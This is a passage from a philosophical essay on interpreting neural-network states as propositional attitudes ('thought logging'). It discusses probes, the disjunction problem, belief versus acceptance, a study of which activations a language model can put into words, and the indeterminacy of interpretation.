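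Edits to language models can have the opposite problem, affecting only some of the related sentences they should affect. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised flying to Rome to see the tower, but when later researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

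Chalmers can accept all this, since he doesn't claim that each attitude has its own place in the network. He also suggests an extension, mechanism logging, which would record the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude. For the chair and the door, all three entries would refer to the same few distances, so a researcher would see that the three attitudes can't vary independently. The sentences would still be true or false in the right circumstances. They omit the representation's format, which matters for planning interventions but not for judging correctness.

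Sometimes a list of sentences is the better description. In the example based on Singal's results, a probe grouped a dog's nose with its middle and its middle with its tail, but not its nose with its tail. No arrangement of objects fits all three answers, so if we specify the content as a set of possible worlds, the set is empty and the state is false of every picture. If we list the claims about each pair separately, we can say that two of the three are right. The list is more informative, and it may also be more faithful, depending on whether later layers use the pairs separately.

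### Whose left?

Researchers may also choose a category that doesn't match what the state tracks. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of networks trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers had used probes to read the state of the board from such a network's activations, such as whether a particular square held a black tile. But labeling tiles "black" and "white" gives very different results from labeling them "my" and "your". Friedman and Duede worry that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network in this way.

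A simple case shows why the labels matter. Suppose a network gives a square the value 1 if its tile belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black tile then produces 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A linear probe for "belongs to the player about to move" that reads only this value will always be right, but a similar probe for "black" will do no better than guessing if colours and turns are evenly mixed.

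A restatement can also fail for chair legs, which Stable Diffusion's activations seemed to match partly by their position in the picture. Suppose a state represents that a leg is on the left of the picture, and we train a probe only on chairs photographed from behind. The leg on the left of the picture is then also the chair's own left leg, so we label the state "the chair's left leg". When we test the probe on a chair that faces the camera, the state is active for the leg on the left of the picture, which is now the chair's right leg. Our restatement is false, even though the state correctly represents where the leg is in the picture.

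English has a better phrase for this state, so we could correct the label. For harder cases, Chalmers suggests new notation for propositions that our language can't express, and he expects researchers to refine their categories over time. This would help with a feature that combines several depth cues in a way no ordinary word describes.

But suppose we record every condition under which a feature is active and define a new word, "vorn", to cover exactly those conditions. The sentence "this surface is vorn" will then be true whenever the feature is active, so the feature can never be wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, and a richer vocabulary doesn't solve it, because we still need a standard from outside the vocabulary to choose a content that the feature could get wrong.

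### The same entry in two logs

Suppose one network compares the distances of a chair and a door, while another only compares their heights in the picture, since lower objects are usually nearer. For an ordinary photograph, both networks' logs may contain the entry "the chair is nearer than the door". If we hang the chair from the ceiling, so that it appears above the door but is still nearer, the first network will be right and the second will be wrong, which the shared entry didn't help us predict.

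Chalmers has two replies. One is to log reasons as well, by linking each attitude to the earlier attitudes that helped produce it. The second network's entry would then link back to "the chair is lower in the picture", so we could anticipate the problem with the hanging chair. His other reply is that different explanations can serve different purposes. He grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better, and claims only that explanations in terms of attitudes have other virtues, like being easy to understand.

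Two networks can also have different attitudes to the same proposition. Friedman and Duede discuss the distinction between belief and acceptance, which means treating a proposition as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not one believes it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance also varies with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to separate the two, and that researchers need to study a system's behaviour in many different settings.

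Their examples are language models, but the distinction also applies to the car's horse detector from earlier, which activated whenever the probability of a horse exceeded 1 in 21, because missing a horse could do so much harm. If we log its activity as the judgment "there is a horse", most entries may be false. If we log it as "treat this as a horse", or as "there is at least a 1 in 21 chance of a horse", the detector may be working correctly. We could test whether a state is like acceptance by changing the car's speed while keeping the view ahead the same. If the state changes, it depends on the stakes. If only the braking changes, the stakes probably affect only later processing.

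### What a language model can put into words

The states of vision networks aren't the only ones that are hard to put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for the parts of a language model's activations that it could put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated how a small change to an activation *h* in one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the same point in the text and later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*, and then computed

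scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)),

where norm rescales the vector, *W* is the model's usual output matrix, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. This gives every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary a score for how strongly the activation disposes the model to say it, on average across contexts.

In the middle layers, about 25 words were typically active at once, and their directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. This small part still had a large influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they replaced only the part of the concept that could be put into words, but in only 5% when they made a change of the same size to the rest of the concept.

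Variance doesn't measure content, and the method covers only concepts that are single items in the model's vocabulary, which excludes "prompt injection" because it appears as two separate words. People may also be able to describe a state that the model can't report. We therefore shouldn't conclude that 90% of the model's content is impossible to put into words.

The study's experiment on line length is closer to the problem with maps. The model read a passage with lines of a fixed width and had to continue it, breaking its own lines at about the right column. It did this well, but no number words or digits appeared among the top-scoring words. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared among the top-scoring words at 20 points in the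 text. The same swap then changed the answer to 65. The pattern was similar across 11 passages.

So the sentence "the line is 46 characters long" can describe the width correctly without identifying the state that controls the line breaks. A log based on the words would change from 46 to 65 after the swap, but the model would still break its lines in the same place. If the breaks are right, we can't infer anything about the state that produced them from the log's new error. A vision-language model might likewise use one state to give a distance in words and another to judge which object is closer, so we would have to assess the two states separately.

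How much a sentence leaves out can also depend on the layer. The researchers mixed the input vectors for two countries in different proportions and put the mixture at the end of sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From just over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other. A sentence that names one country would leave out a difference of degree in the early layers, but much less in the later ones.

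### More than one log

Suppose a robot approaches a door that is eight metres away and stops after five metres. We could write either of these logs:

| | Judgment | Goal | Is the judgment right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First log | The door is five metres away | Stop at the door | No |
| Second log | The door is eight metres away | Stop three metres before the door | Yes |

Both logs explain why the robot stopped where it did, but only the first contains a mistaken judgment. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that this kind of problem threatens all thought logging. It draws on W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, who studied how an interpreter could work out from scratch what someone means and believes. On their approach, the right interpretation is the one that best makes sense of the agent as rational, but several incompatible interpretations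 may do this equally well. The log would then depend on the interpreter's choices and not just on facts about the system.

More evidence can rule out some logs. If we move the door to 16 metres, a robot that aims to stop three metres short of the door should stop at 13. If the robot stops at ten, we can reject the second log. But we could replace it with one in which the robot judges the distance correctly and aims to stop five-eighths of the way there. Looking inside the network may not settle the matter either. A value of 5 for the door eight metres away could mean five metres, or five units of 1.6 metres each.

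Chalmers allows interpreters to use a network's activations, weights and history, and relevant facts about its environment, as well as its behaviour. He thinks theories that rely only on how a system uses a state often leave its content indeterminate, and notes that philosophers increasingly combine use with the information the state carries. For the robot, history may be the most useful evidence. If training penalised it for every metre between its stopping point and the door, stopping three metres short was a failure by that standard. The first log can be used to explain that failure. Under the second, stopping there counts as a success at a goal that training never rewarded.

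An interpreter also has to decide how much a content depends on the system's surroundings. Chalmers suggests that when the relevant facts about the environment are unavailable, a log could use content that depends only on internal states, often a description such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This could hide errors in vision. If a real corridor and a painted one produce the same activations, the description "something that looks like a corridor" is true of both, so a log that used only such descriptions would not show that the network had mistaken the painting for a corridor.

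The abstract concludes that we must either give up the view that the best interpretation fixes attitudes or find stricter constraints on interpretation. But we may not need a unique log to judge correctness. Suppose we can't tell from the evidence whether a state represents a door as exactly five metres away or as between four and six. If the door is at eight metres, the state is wrong on both interpretations, so we don't need to choose between them. If the door is at 5.5 metres, the state is wrong on the first interpretation and right on the second. We then can't judge the state until we have a reason to prefer one interpretation, such as a task that requires more precision.
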